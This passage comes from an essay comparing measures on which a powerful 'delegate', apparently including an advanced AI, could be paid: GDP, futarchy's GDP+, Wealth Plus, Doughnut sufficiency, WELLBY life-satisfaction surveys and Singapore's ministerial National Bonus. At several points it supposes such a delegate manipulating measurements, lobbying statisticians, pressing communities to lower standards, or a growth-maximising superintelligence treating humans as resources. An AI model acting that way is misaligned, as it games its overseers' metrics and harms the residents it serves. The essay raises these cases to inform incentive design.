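But NDP is harder to measure. In its experimental estimates, the IMF (2026) approximates depletion by subtracting the extractive industry's whole net operating surplus. This is crude, because some of a mining company's profit can come from being well run.

The revision also creates at least one new incentive. United Nations statisticians listed twelve conceptual changes, four of which affect GDP or NDP. One of the twelve treats the data that firms collect and use in production as a produced asset. A delegate paid under these rules could gain when companies gathered more information about their customers.

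Unpaid household work stays outside GDP. Zwijnenburg and Payne (2024) describe new chapters on wellbeing and sustainability that cover unpaid work, education and health in additional accounts. The working group also recommended that every country publish income and wealth for each tenth of its households, but admitted that nobody can enforce its recommendations. People who want a stake to reflect care or inequality should therefore have better figures to use, but they will have to add them to GDP themselves. They would also have to specify which edition of the rules applies. Otherwise the delegate's pay could jump whenever the rules changed, and the delegate would have a reason to lobby the statisticians.

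### GDP+ and Wealth Plus

Robin Hanson, who proposed selling claims on people's future taxes, has also designed a form of government, which he calls futarchy, around an expanded GDP. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) proposes that citizens elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare, GDP+, and oversee its measurement. Each proposed policy would then be judged by how much speculators in prediction markets expected it to raise GDP+.

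Suppose the proposal is a bill on patents. Traders can buy an asset that pays in proportion to future GDP+ in two markets, one conditional on the bill passing and the other on it failing. When parliament decides, the market whose condition was not met cancels its trades. If the asset's price is clearly higher in the first market, traders expect the bill to raise GDP+, and it becomes law. Hanson would pay the winners in something worth holding for decades, such as shares in a stock index fund. If GDP+ were 0.127, each asset would be worth 0.127 of a share.

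The representatives can fix any of the omissions above by adding leisure, health or forests to GDP+ and giving each a weight. They could also count people in other countries. Hanson suggests giving allies and likely immigrants half a citizen's weight, and everyone else in the world a tenth. He sees no reason to leave out any factor that contributes substantially to welfare, even if the best measure of it is noisy. Speculators bet on an average, so errors that are as often too high as too low mostly cancel out.

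People could also pay a delegate in these assets. Their price today would depend on what traders expect GDP+ to be in the distant future, so even a delegate that planned to leave next year would lose money by ruining the country, as the shareholders of Yarvin's company would. But a delegate, unlike most speculators, can interfere with the measurement, and vague measures of health or safety make this easier. Hanson wants measuring agencies with enough redundancy, monitoring and independence to deter most corruption, and people would have to defend these agencies against the delegate whose pay depends on their measurements.

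Hanson thinks plain GDP might be good enough. He accepts that it leaves out many things, but he expects a country that always chose the best policies for raising its average future GDP to be happier and much richer within a few decades than it would otherwise be.

The economist Tyler Cowen has said that he would bet against futarchy because he doubts that values and beliefs separate so easily. In his book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he proposes a measure called Wealth Plus, which corrects GDP's omissions by adding leisure, household production and environmental amenities. When the father in the earlier example takes his job, Wealth Plus counts the nursery's 20,000 but subtracts the value of the care he no longer provides. How far Wealth Plus differs from GDP depends on the prices given to things like an hour of leisure or a clean river, and Cowen does not supply them.

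He wants societies to maximise the sustainable growth of Wealth Plus over the long run, subject to human rights that are nearly absolute. The rights should limit how the total is pursued, not be counted in it, because if freedom from forced labour were one more item in the sum, enough extra output would justify enslaving people.

A constraint of this kind is hard to write into a delegate's pay. The simplest way is to cancel the pay for any year in which the delegate violates somebody's rights. But this needs a judge whom the delegate cannot replace, and Cowen wrote his rule for societies that already have courts. Canceling the pay also fails if the delegate gains more from the violation than it loses in pay.

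### Growth or enough

Post-growth economists reject the aim of ever more output, at least in wealthy countries. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, give three reasons. Production is closely tied to the use of energy and materials, extra income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs, and growth in wealthy countries has been slowing. They think the aim becomes much more dangerous if people give it to an advanced AI, because a superintelligent system that pursued endless growth might treat humans as resources for its own expansion.

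More efficient production would not remove O'Neill and colleagues' worry. When a factory uses less energy for each car, its owners tend to build more cars, which is known as the rebound effect. If AI brought explosive growth, O'Neill and colleagues expect the scale of production to outweigh any savings. They instead favour caps on resource use, including data centres' energy use.

They propose replacing maximising with satisficing, which means reaching a sufficient level of several things at once without pursuing any to the extreme. They take the levels from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut". Its inner edge is a set of social minimums, such as health, education and access to energy, and its outer edge is a set of environmental limits. A society should stay between the two. A surplus in one area, such as energy, cannot make up for a shortage in another, such as health care.

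O'Neill and colleagues don't give a formula for paying a delegate, but one in the same spirit would score each minimum and each limit from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the society has met it, and pay the delegate according to the lowest score. If food scores 1, housing 0.9 and the climate 0.6, the delegate earns 0.6 and can earn more only by improving the climate score. Once every score is 1, the delegate has no reason to expand anything further, which is the formula's main attraction for anyone who fears a powerful maximiser.

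Advocates of growth reply that small differences in growth rates produce enormous differences in income over time. Cowen writes that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were. O'Neill and colleagues themselves note that billions of people cannot meet their essential needs, and more output is the most proven remedy for them. Advocates also point to countries such as Britain, which has cut its carbon emissions roughly in half since 1990 while its economy grew. This is good evidence that growth doesn't have to raise emissions, but much weaker evidence about materials and land, or about an economy that doubles every few years.

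Their best argument against a stake in sufficiency is that nobody knows in advance what "enough" will include. A delegate paid to meet the medical standards of 1900 would have had no reason to look for antibiotics. People can raise the standards as they learn more, and O'Neill and colleagues want communities to decide together what is enough. But the delegate earns more when the standards are easy to meet, so it has a reason to persuade those communities to set them low.

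## The case for measured wellbeing

A stake in measured wellbeing would let the residents decide what counts as doing well, since the delegate would earn more when residents reported being more satisfied with their lives. Revenue, output and fixed standards all leave that decision to somebody else.

In *A Happy Choice*, Frijters, Clark and colleagues (2019) argue that wellbeing should be the goal of government. They trace the idea to the ancient Greeks and treat economic growth as a proxy for wellbeing. People want income because they expect it to improve their lives, so a government that can measure how well their lives are going should aim to improve that directly.

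Output can grow without improving wellbeing. The economist Richard Easterlin found in 1974 that American output had grown by nearly half between 1956 and 1970 while average happiness had not risen. He suggested that people get used to what they have and compare it with what others have. Frijters and colleagues think his finding has held up in many rich countries, though economists still dispute how widely it applies. If people do compare, one person's pay rise makes a neighbour feel poorer. A delegate with a stake in GDP is paid for the rise and loses nothing for the neighbour's disappointment, but the average answer to a wellbeing survey reflects both.

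An average of survey answers also gives the same weight to a pensioner, a full-time worker and a woman who looks after her disabled brother without pay. By contrast, a 10 percent pay rise for somebody who earns 200,000 adds twenty times as much to GDP as a 10 percent rise for somebody who earns 10,000. A delegate whose stake depends on the survey therefore has a reason to improve the lives of people who produce nothing it could sell or tax.

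*Happiness and public choice* (Frey and Stutzer, 2010) adds that life satisfaction surveys reflect the results of public services. GDP counts these services mostly at cost, so a hospital that doubles its spending without curing more patients still raises GDP. The extra spending would raise life satisfaction only if it made people's lives better.

Tying the stake to measured wellbeing would change the delegate's priorities a good deal. Frijters and colleagues collected estimates of how much various events change a person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

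| Change in a person's life | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| From good to poor physical health (UK) | −1.08 |
| Recovery from depression | +0.71 |
| Losing a job (UK) | −0.46 |
| Separating from a partner (UK) | −0.40 |
| Finding a partner (UK) | +0.28 |
| Doubling of household income (UK) | +0.14 |

On these figures, curing one person's depression is worth as much as doubling the incomes of five people. But the income estimate may be too low. In a study of 3,362 Swedish lottery winners, a 10 percent rise in lifetime income added about 0.04 points for every remaining year of life, or roughly 0.3 for a doubling. A cure would then be worth between two and three doublings.

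Income matters more when countries are compared. Among British adults, income accounts for about 10 percent of the differences in life satisfaction that Frijters and colleagues can explain, while depression and anxiety account for 46 percent. Between countries, income accounts for 49 percent. A delegate governing a poor country would still have good reason to pursue growth.

### How surveys measure life satisfaction

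Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" They answer with a whole number from 0, "not at all", to 10, "completely", and statisticians average the answers. The survey also asks how happy and how anxious people felt the day before, and how worthwhile they find the things they do. It samples more than 300,000 adults a year, according to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021).

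Most economists in the field prefer the life satisfaction question because it is cheap and easy to understand. In large British and German surveys, about 1 percent of respondents leave it blank, which is less than the share who refuse to give their income.

Researchers have checked people's reports of their own happiness against other evidence. When friends, relatives, interviewers or strangers listening to a recorded interview guess how happy a respondent is, they tend to agree with the respondent. When researchers exposed people to a cold virus, those who had reported more positive emotions were less likely to catch a cold.

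Answers to wellbeing questions also predict what happens to people later. Workers who are less satisfied with their jobs are more likely to quit, and unhappy couples are more likely to split up. In British data, people whose wellbeing fell most when they lost a job were the quickest to find another. Older people in England who reported higher wellbeing were more likely to be alive six years later.

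Some of the evidence for using life satisfaction is weaker than it first appears. Frijters and colleagues cite a study of 180 nuns in which those who, as young women, wrote the most cheerful accounts of their lives were more likely to be alive sixty years later. But the researchers scored the nuns' writing rather than asking them to rate their satisfaction. Frijters and colleagues also favour life satisfaction because its results match common sense, such as the finding that unemployed people are less satisfied. They criticise a rival method, which adds up people's moods over a day, partly because it finds that unemployment does not make people unhappy. But if a measure is chosen because it gives the expected results, those results are weaker evidence.

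Another test is whether people would choose the life they expect to be happier. In 2012 Daniel Benjamin and colleagues offered respondents hypothetical choices, such as between a job with more pay and one that allowed more sleep. In 16 of the 17 choices, at least three quarters of people chose the option they thought would make them happier. Expected happiness alone explained 38 percent of the variation in students' choices. Adding eleven other considerations, including social status and a sense of purpose, raised this to only 41 percent. These respondents seem to have wanted mostly happiness, though their choices were hypothetical.

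### WELLBYs and their price

An average shows how a population is doing, but a designer who wants to pay for particular improvements needs a total. This is what the WELLBY provides. If a programme raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.3 points for two years, it produces

0.3 × 1,000 × 2 = 600 WELLBYs.

HM Treasury recommends valuing each WELLBY, a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction on a 0–10 scale for one year, at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The programme's 600 WELLBYs are then worth £7.8 million, with a range of £6 million to £9.6 million. Officials should also discount future wellbeing by 1.5 percent a year, which reduces the central figure by about £60,000.

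The value rises over time under the Treasury's formula. The Centre for Economic Performance (CEP) at the London School of Economics puts it at £15,920 in 2024 prices, which makes the same programme worth about £9.6 million.

The £13,000 figure is a compromise. According to the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper*, officials set the lower end of the range to match the price the government already put on a year of healthy life, and took the upper end from research on what people would pay for more life satisfaction. The price is the same for everyone, so a point gained by a cleaner is worth as much as a point gained by a surgeon, even though the surgeon could pay more for it.

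A government with a fixed budget can choose between programmes without this price. Frijters and colleagues would have it rank them by WELLBYs per pound and fund them from the top until the money runs out. In an invented example from HM Treasury, one support programme costs £2,000 per patient and raises life satisfaction by an average of 0.63 points over a year, which works out at about £3,200 per WELLBY. Another costs £550 per patient and raises it by 0.55 points, or £1,000 per WELLBY. The government would fund the second programme first, although it helps each patient slightly less.

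Extra years of life are harder to count, because somebody has to decide which level of satisfaction is no better than being dead. Suppose a medicine gives a man five more years at a satisfaction of 6. If the level equal to death is 0, he gains 30 WELLBYs. One British study asked people at what level they would be indifferent between living on and dying, and put that level at around 2. He then gains only 20, and five more years at a satisfaction of 1 would count as a loss of 5. A delegate paid on this total would lose money by keeping people below that level alive, so its terms would have to rule out counting anyone's survival as a loss.

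### What governments do with these figures

Britain has gone further than most countries in writing wellbeing into its rules for public spending. *The Green Book (2026)*, the government's manual for judging spending proposals, lists the WELLBY as an accepted way to value benefits that have no market price. However, officials may not approve or reject a proposal on a single number. They must also consider risks, the effect on public finances, who gains and who loses, and benefits they cannot value in money.

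The guidance on WELLBYs dates from 2021 and seems unlikely to change soon. On 23 June 2026 a member of parliament asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update it. Her reply, recorded in Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), referred to the existing guidance and the new *Green Book* but announced no revision. Work on related values continues under a £75,300 government contract, listed on Contracts Finder (2026), which hired researchers between January and March 2026 to put money values on a set of social and community benefits.

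Officials also use the method to judge programmes after they have run. The Scottish Government, for instance, has used WELLBYs to value what people gain from moving into work, on top of their wages. The ONS publishes average life satisfaction beside GDP per head, and the two moved broadly together until the pandemic, when they diverged sharply. It also reports the share of adults with low life satisfaction, which was 4.9 percent in the last three months of 2025.

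None of these uses sets anyone's pay, and no government appears to have tied an official's salary to average life satisfaction. The closest thing to such a stake may be an election, though it gives no incentive to a delegate that voters cannot remove. The World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report* (2026), from a group that campaigns for wellbeing policy, finds in data from 1996 to 2025 that governments win a larger share of the vote when wellbeing is higher.

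### Whether the averages can be ranked

To average satisfaction scores, statisticians have to assume that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 7 to 8. But the scores only rank people's levels of satisfaction. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang show in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that a comparison of two averages can depend entirely on this assumption.

Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while in a second town half the people answer 4 and half answer 9. The second town has the higher average, 6.5. Now suppose the steps near the bottom of the scale are larger than they look, so that answers of 4, 6 and 9 correspond to true levels of 2, 6 and 8. People still rank in the same order, but the second town's average is now 5, below the first town's 6.

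Each answer also covers a range of feelings, since two people who both answer 7 need not be equally satisfied. Economists often deal with this by assuming that satisfaction in each group follows a bell curve, with a mean μ and a variance σ², which measures how widely people differ. Bond and Lang point out that satisfaction could just as well be a stretched version of the curve. If a person's place on the curve is x and their true satisfaction is e^(cx), where c is a positive number, the group's average becomes

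e^(cμ + c²σ²/2).

A larger variance now raises the average. If group 1 has the higher mean and group 2 the larger variance, group 2 overtakes once

c > 2(μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₂² − σ₁²).

If group 1 has both the higher mean and the larger variance, stretching the lower end of the scale reverses the ranking instead. Reversal is impossible only when the variances are exactly equal, which they almost never are in real groups. Bond and Lang reversed the standard result in each of nine well-known areas of happiness research.

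How worrying this is depends on how much the scale has to be stretched to reverse a ranking. If one group has a mean of 7.2 and a variance of 4, and another has a mean of 7 and a variance of 5, the ranking reverses when c passes 0.4. At that value the step from 9 to 10 is worth about 37 times as much as the step from 0 to 1, which is hard to believe. If the means differ by only 0.05, the ranking reverses when c passes 0.1, where the top step is worth about 2.5 times the bottom one, and nobody can confidently rule out a ratio of that size.

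Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argue in *How Much Can We Learn from Happiness Data?* (2020) that many of the main findings would reverse only if people used the scale very unevenly. Frijters and colleagues cite some evidence that people don't. When researchers asked people the same question twice, the two answers differed by about as much for satisfied people as for dissatisfied ones, as one would expect if the steps on the scale were equal. Other economists compare medians, because stretching the scale never changes which person is in the middle. But a delegate paid on the median would gain nothing by helping anyone who stayed below it.

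Uneven steps on the wellbeing scale matter for a stake even if every ranking is right. A contract can name the average of the reported numbers, so there need be no dispute about what the delegate has earned. The delegate would then treat all points as equal and raise scores wherever a point costs least. If moving somebody from 2 to 3 does more good than moving somebody from 8 to 9 but costs twice as much, the delegate will help the happier person first. The designers could give more weight to points near the bottom, and Frijters and colleagues suggest asking the public how much more.

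### People who use the scale differently

Two people with equally good lives may give different answers because one of them avoids extreme numbers or thinks it boastful to say 9. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin et al., 2023) tries to measure such habits with calibration questions, which ask everybody to rate the same thing, such as how dark a circle is or how well an imaginary person's life is going. Differences in these ratings should come from how people use the scale.

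Suppose most respondents rate two imaginary lives at 4 and 8, while Ann rates them at 6 and 9. Each of her ratings equals three quarters of the usual one, plus 3. If she then rates her own life at 7, most respondents would rate it at about 5.3.

Benjamin and colleagues tried their questions on about 3,350 people online. They found large differences in how people used the scale, some of them linked to characteristics such as age, and correcting for them changed some standard results. But the correction depends on how well the calibration questions work. Someone who rates the darkness of a circle generously may not rate their own life generously, and two readers may imagine different things from the same description.

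Consistent habits in how people answer wellbeing surveys do less harm when a delegate's pay depends on changes within one population. Someone who always answers a point too high does so both before and after a new policy, so the habit doesn't affect the measured change. Comparisons go wrong when the mix of people changes, for instance because a country ages or many migrants arrive, or when people change what they mean by a number.

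Such a shift could help explain Easterlin's result. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025), Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik use old American surveys that asked people to rate their past lives as well as their present ones. After correcting for changes in how people used the scale, they find that American wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. If they are right, a delegate paid on the raw average for those years would have earned almost nothing for a large improvement. But their correction relies on memory, and people may remember the past as worse than it was.

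### Small effects and a scale that stops at ten

Most policies change national life satisfaction by far less than a survey can detect. Britain has roughly 55 million adults, so the programme worth 600 WELLBYs would raise the national average by about five millionths of a point in each of its two years. If answers have a standard deviation of about 2 points, chance alone will often move the average by up to 0.01 points even with 300,000 respondents a year, and by up to 0.18 points with 1,000.

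Across 55 million adults, even a sampling error of a hundredth of a point amounts to 550,000 WELLBYs, worth almost £9 billion at CEP's price. A delegate with a 1 percent share could gain or lose nearly £90 million because of that error.

Averaging over several years reduces the noise, and large changes stand out anyway. The World Wellbeing Movement reports that British life satisfaction has fallen by 0.2 points since 2019, about twenty times the margin of error for the larger sample. But that period includes the pandemic, and a bigger sample cannot separate its effects from the government's.

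The alternative is to pay for directly measured improvements. HM Treasury trusts well-run randomised trials most, followed by natural experiments such as lotteries, where chance decides who is affected. A trial with a few thousand patients can detect a gain of 0.3 points that no national survey would show. The Treasury warns that even a good study will probably miss the effect of a slight change in road safety or one trip to the cinema. Paying by trial would also leave the delegate unpenalised for any harm that nobody thought to test for, so the scheme would still need the national average as a check.

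The scale also stops at 10, so somebody who gives that answer cannot report any later improvement in their life. With a British average of around 7.5, no government could add more than about 2.5 points. If lives can keep getting better for centuries, the index will eventually stop rising unless people raise their standards, in which case it will understate the improvement. The limit does have the advantage of capping the delegate's possible reward from a given population. But the delegate would still be rewarded for each small step towards the top, and those steps might require large sacrifices from everyone else.

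Frijters and colleagues concede that people can lie in surveys and that a questionnaire's wording and layout can change the answers. The economists Bruno Frey and Jana Gallus have warned that governments would manipulate a happiness index once it mattered. People may also report contentment because they are used to bad conditions. Some critics object on principle to a government managing its citizens' satisfaction.

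### People who cannot answer

Even an honestly run survey leaves out a large part of the population. The British one covers only people aged 16 and over, which excludes roughly a fifth of residents. Many older children could answer a simpler question, but a point on a child's scale may not mean the same as a point on an adult's. Isaac Parkes of CEP has proposed a separate unit, the C-WELLBY, so that officials can also put a value on improvements in children's lives.

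Children under about ten and people with severe dementia usually can't say for themselves how satisfied they are, so Frijters and colleagues suggest asking their carers to estimate it. The carer may know the person well, but an exhausted daughter may see her father's life as worse than he finds it, and a nursing home that rates its own residents' satisfaction has a reason to rate it too high. If the delegate pays the home, the delegate can influence the rating too.

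The survey also leaves out people in care homes and prisons, who depend on the authorities for almost everything. A delegate could cut the food budget in every prison without lowering the index, except through the distress of prisoners' families. Interviewers could visit these places, as long as residents could answer in private and without fear of the staff.

Nobody can survey future people, so policy analysts can only forecast how a decision will affect them. They can then discount the result, and at 1.5 percent a year a WELLBY thirty years from now counts for about 0.64 of one today. A delegate paid on this year's survey answers has no reason to repair a dam that will fail in fifty years unless people alive now are worried about it. Total wellbeing also depends on how many people are born. Frijters and colleagues note that if only the total counts, trebling the number of births would be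 an improvement even if each person had half as many WELLBYs.

The index also leaves out animals, although many of them can suffer. They affect it only through people who care about them or depend on them. If cheaper meat makes shoppers slightly more satisfied, the delegate gains from crowding more hens into a shed, however badly the hens live.

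## The case for several measures at once

A delegate with a stake in output gains from a longer working week. If it also has a stake in life satisfaction, it has to weigh that gain against the lower satisfaction that tired workers may report. Each measure can capture harm that the other misses. Several figures are also harder to fake than one, as long as different people collect them, and a chance error in one may offset an error in another.

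Singapore has tied part of each minister's pay to four national figures since May 2011. The rules, the targets and some of the payouts are public.

### Singapore's National Bonus

The reference salary for an entry-level minister in Singapore has been S$1.1 million a year, made up of 13 months' fixed salary and, in a normal year, 7 months of bonuses. One of the bonuses used to depend only on GDP growth. According to the Singapore Government's *Salaries for a Capable and Committed Government* (2012), it paid ministers nothing if the economy grew by 2 percent or less, and a month's salary for each further percentage point, up to eight months at 10 percent.

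After the 2011 election, the prime minister appointed a committee to review salaries, and it replaced the GDP Bonus with a National Bonus. The new bonus is based on four equally weighted indicators: unemployment among citizens, growth in citizens' real median income, growth in their real income at the 20th percentile (the income that a fifth of earners fall below), and real GDP growth. Each indicator scores 0, 50, 100, 150 or 200 percent, depending on which band the year's figure falls into. Ministers receive three months' salary if all four meet their targets, up to a maximum of six months' if they exceed them. Eugene Tan, a legal scholar at Singapore Management University, saw the change as a move away from a long fixation with GDP.

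The opposition Singapore Democratic Party's *Peg ministers' salaries to poorest 20 percent* (2011) would have tied ministers' whole salary to the incomes of the poorest fifth. The Ministerial Salary Review Committee thought that any such peg would need an arbitrary multiplier, but it liked the idea of rewarding growth in low incomes and included that in the bonus. The Workers' Party's *WP's statement on the Ministerial Salary Review Committee's report* (2012) proposed judging results over a government's whole term and deferring some of the bonus. The committee had considered averaging over several years but rejected it because the bonus would no longer reflect performance in any one year. Using single-year results keeps the formula simple, but it gives ministers no credit for a school reform that raises incomes ten years later.

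A third committee reported in 2026. The government accepted its main recommendations in September, according to the Public Service Division's *Building a strong team for Singapore* (2026). The reference salary rises to S$1.8 million, but serving ministers get an immediate increase of at most 9 percent. Salary ranges widen, some grades merge, and the bonus has new targets from 1 January 2027. The government kept the four indicators and their equal weights.

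The table applies both sets of targets to an invented year.

| Indicator | Old target | New target | Invented year | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4% to under 4.5% | 3% to under 3.5% | 3.2% | 200% | 100% |
| Median income growth | 2% to under 3% | 2.5% to under 3.5% | 2.4% | 100% | 50% |
| 20th-percentile income growth | 2% to under 3% | 3% to under 4% | 3.0% | 150% | 100% |
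| GDP growth | 3% to under 5% | 2% to under 4% | 2.6% | 50% | 100% |
| Average score | | | | 125% | 87.5% |
| Bonus in months of salary | | | | 3.75 | 2.625 |

The old GDP Bonus would have paid 0.6 months for the same year. The new targets cost a minister about S$62,000 at S$55,000 a month, the entry-level rate under the old reference salary. They also make the payout jump at a threshold, so another tenth of a point on median income growth would bring in S$20,625.

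The old targets were fairly easy to beat. In *Salary components of Ministers and Prime Minister* (2018), a reply to a parliamentary question, then deputy prime minister Teo Chee Hean put the National Bonus for 2013 to 2017 at between 3.4 and 4.9 months, with an average of 4.1. Meeting every target would have paid 3 months. In *2017 Review of Salaries for President, Prime Minister, Speaker, Deputy Speaker* (2017), the 2017 Review Committee proposed a stricter unemployment target of 3.25 to 3.75 percent, but the government left the whole scheme unchanged. Ministers therefore still received a double score whenever unemployment fell below 3.5 percent.

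The new targets for jobs and incomes are harder to meet, but the growth target is easier. Chan (2026), in *Ministerial Statement by Coordinating Minister for Public Services, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, defends the lower growth target by pointing to the trade ministry's forecast of 2 to 3 percent a year for the next decade. The 2017 Review Committee used the same forecast but chose a target of 2.5 to 4.5 percent because it was more rigorous. Growth has averaged about 2.6 percent over the past decade, so an average year now earns full marks. The ministry that produced the forecast answers to a minister whose bonus depends on the target. Nothing suggests that anyone skewed the forecast, but a delegate with weaker overseers than Singapore's could exploit such an arrangement.

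### Who the indicators cover

AskGov's *What is the National Bonus?*, the government's current explainer, describes the 20th-percentile indicator as the income growth of "lower-income Singapore Citizens". The figures cover only people who earn, not all poor citizens. The bonus almost certainly uses the manpower ministry's standard income series, which covers citizens in full-time work. If so, the two income indicators leave out part-time workers, as well as pensioners, children, full-time carers and anyone without a job.

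The unemployment rate counts people without jobs only if they are looking for one. A woman who gives up her search to care for her father is no longer counted. Roughly two in five of Singapore's residents are not citizens, and they affect the bonus only through GDP. A migrant builder's work therefore adds to the bonus, but his wages and the state of his dormitory affect it only if they change what he produces.

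A percentile also reflects little of what happens to the people below it. Somebody at the 10th percentile could lose half of their pay without changing the income at the 20th. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, would reflect that loss. The 2012 committee decided against it because the two income indicators are more directly tied to raising ordinary and low incomes. That was a reasonable concern, since a delegate can also improve the Gini coefficient by making rich people poorer. But under the two chosen percentiles, ministers get no direct reward for helping the poorest tenth of workers.

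None of the four indicators covers health, safety, the environment or free time. The 2017 Review Committee considered adding a measure of quality of life or satisfaction but found none that it judged robust, quantifiable and intuitive. The 2026 committee also found no measure that was yet robust, objective and regular enough to include. Chan told parliament that the government would explore adding one when a suitable measure becomes available.

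Pritam Singh, leader of the Workers' Party, wants fewer measures. Mothership's *S'pore Budget should include 'report card' to track successes & shortcomings* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he noted official remarks that GDP growth may no longer create jobs, and asked whether three of the four components of the ministers' bonus were still fit for purpose. He also asked how far ministers should earn a bonus for low-paid workers' income growth if it comes from the progressive wage model, Singapore's system of minimum pay ladders, and not from productivity. He would tie the bonus to a single outcome, "good jobs for Singaporeans in the age of AI".

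In September the government instead decided to keep every indicator and raise three of the targets. Singh's warning about GDP is a good argument against paying ministers for growth alone, but it also strengthens the case for separate indicators for jobs and incomes, which add the most information when they stop moving with GDP. These indicators can also check each other. If a minimum wage raised low pay by putting people out of work, for example, the unemployment score would fall. "Good jobs" would need several measures too, since a job can pay well and still be insecure or exhausting.

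The four indicators are less useful as checks on each other when they move together, as they tend to in a recession. In 2009, the old pay formula cut ministers' salaries by 22 percent because of the global financial crisis, which began abroad. The four indicators would probably have fallen together then too.

### What happens to unmeasured work

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who gave the earlier example of teachers paid by test scores, analyze the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, and tying pay closely to those tasks draws effort away from the rest.

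Take two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first. If pay rises in a straight line with the measured result, the best rate of pay for it is

a = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of one more unit of work on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much harder work on one task makes work on the other. In the bottom line, σ² is the amount of chance in the measured result and r is how much the worker dislikes risk. Pay should depend less on a noisy measure because the worker wants compensation for the risk.

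The main result is in the numerator. Suppose C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5. If a unit of unmeasured work is worth nothing, the numerator is B₁. If it is worth twice as much as a unit of measured work, the numerator is zero and the employer should pay a flat salary. If it is worth still more, the employer should charge the worker for good results on the measured task. When the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative. Rewarding one task then improves both, so pay should depend more strongly on the measured result.

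Suppose the employer is considering whether to measure more tasks, and its delegate has three areas of work: incomes, jobs and flood defences. The delegate puts x₁, x₂ and x₃ units of effort into them, S in total, at a cost to itself of ¼(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + ¼S². It cares enough about residents to value each unit of effort at 1 even without pay, and it is paid an extra a per unit in any area the stake covers. Its best effort in each area is then 2(1 + a) − S, where a is zero if the stake does not cover that area.

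| Pay per unit of effort | Incomes | Jobs | Flood defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 for incomes | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.15 each for incomes and jobs | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 each for incomes and jobs | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Tying the delegate's stake to jobs as well helps jobs. It doesn't help flood defences, which neither measure covers, if the designers spread the same pay over both measures, and it makes them worse if the second measure brings extra pay. In this example, the harm to unmeasured work depends on the total strength of the pay, not on how many measures share it. Adding measures therefore protects only the things they cover, unless the designers also hold down the total.

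In 2012, Singapore's committee increased the number of indicators from one to four. It also cut the largest possible bonus from eight months' salary to six because it wanted pay to vary less from year to year. When the targets are met, the National Bonus is 3 of the 20 months' salary an ordinary minister receives in a year, or 15 percent. The smaller bonus may have done more than the extra indicators to protect public services that no indicator covers.

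The Workers' Party's 2012 formula would have weakened the incentive further by making 19 percent of a minister's pay variable, compared with 35 percent under the government's formula. Teo objected that this loosens the link between pay and performance, but on Holmström and Milgrom's account a looser link can be an advantage. Singh (2026), in *Speech by Pritam Singh On Debate on Ministerial Statement (Salary Review)*, still preferred a more modest variable part. He noted that ministers' total bonuses averaged 9.7 months between 2013 and 2017, above the norm of 7. Chan (2026), in *Question on political office holders' compensation ranges and bonuses*, was asked for the ranges from 2018 to 2024 but gave the actual range only for the bonus that all civil servants receive.

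Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made a similar argument against ranking ministers in public. In *PM Lawrence Wong's Wrap-up Speech on Government's Response* (2026), he warned that judging them by what is visible and popular now could encourage the wrong behaviour, because some important decisions take years to show results and some are unpopular at first.

Weak incentives work only if the delegate has another reason to do the unmeasured work. Holmström and Milgrom's case for a flat salary assumes a worker who will do a fair amount without a bonus and doesn't much mind how that effort is divided among tasks. Singapore's ministers plausibly fit this, since they may care about the country, and Wong describes the voters' power to choose another team as the final accountability. In the example above, a delegate that valued effort at zero would do nothing for flood defences, whatever its stake in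 incomes and jobs, so reducing that stake would not help. Weak incentives therefore suit a delegate that residents already have some reason to trust, and offer little protection against one that is powerful and indifferent to them.

### Dashboards and weights

Several measures can be published side by side instead of being combined. In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on measuring economic performance and social progress. Its 2009 report listed eight parts of wellbeing: material living standards, health, education, work and other activities, political voice, social connections, the environment, and security. The commission favoured a dashboard of separate figures, at least for judging whether progress can last. It compared a single number to a car gauge that added the speed to the fuel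 left in the tank, so that the driver could read neither.

The United Nations has taken the same approach. In the Pact for the Future of September 2024, its members called for an independent expert group to recommend a limited number of indicators that "complement and go beyond" GDP. The indicators are meant to apply in every country but remain under each country's control. An international list would make it harder for a delegate to choose flattering indicators, although the delegate's own officials might still collect the figures.

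Even with several measures, somebody still has to weigh them against each other, because the delegate's payment is a single sum. Two gauges on a dashboard can stay separate because the driver looks at both and decides what to do.

Whoever sets the stake can leave the weighting of the measures to a judge. In Singapore, the prime minister looks at each minister's work as a whole and awards a Performance Bonus of up to six months' salary. A judge can notice things that no indicator covers and overlook a bad year that was nobody's fault. But the prime minister gets no Performance Bonus, because nobody assesses him each year. He gets twice the National Bonus instead, which comes to 30 percent of his normal pay. A delegate that answers to nobody is in the same position. The more powerful a delegate is, the more its stake has to rely on a formula with weights fixed in advance.

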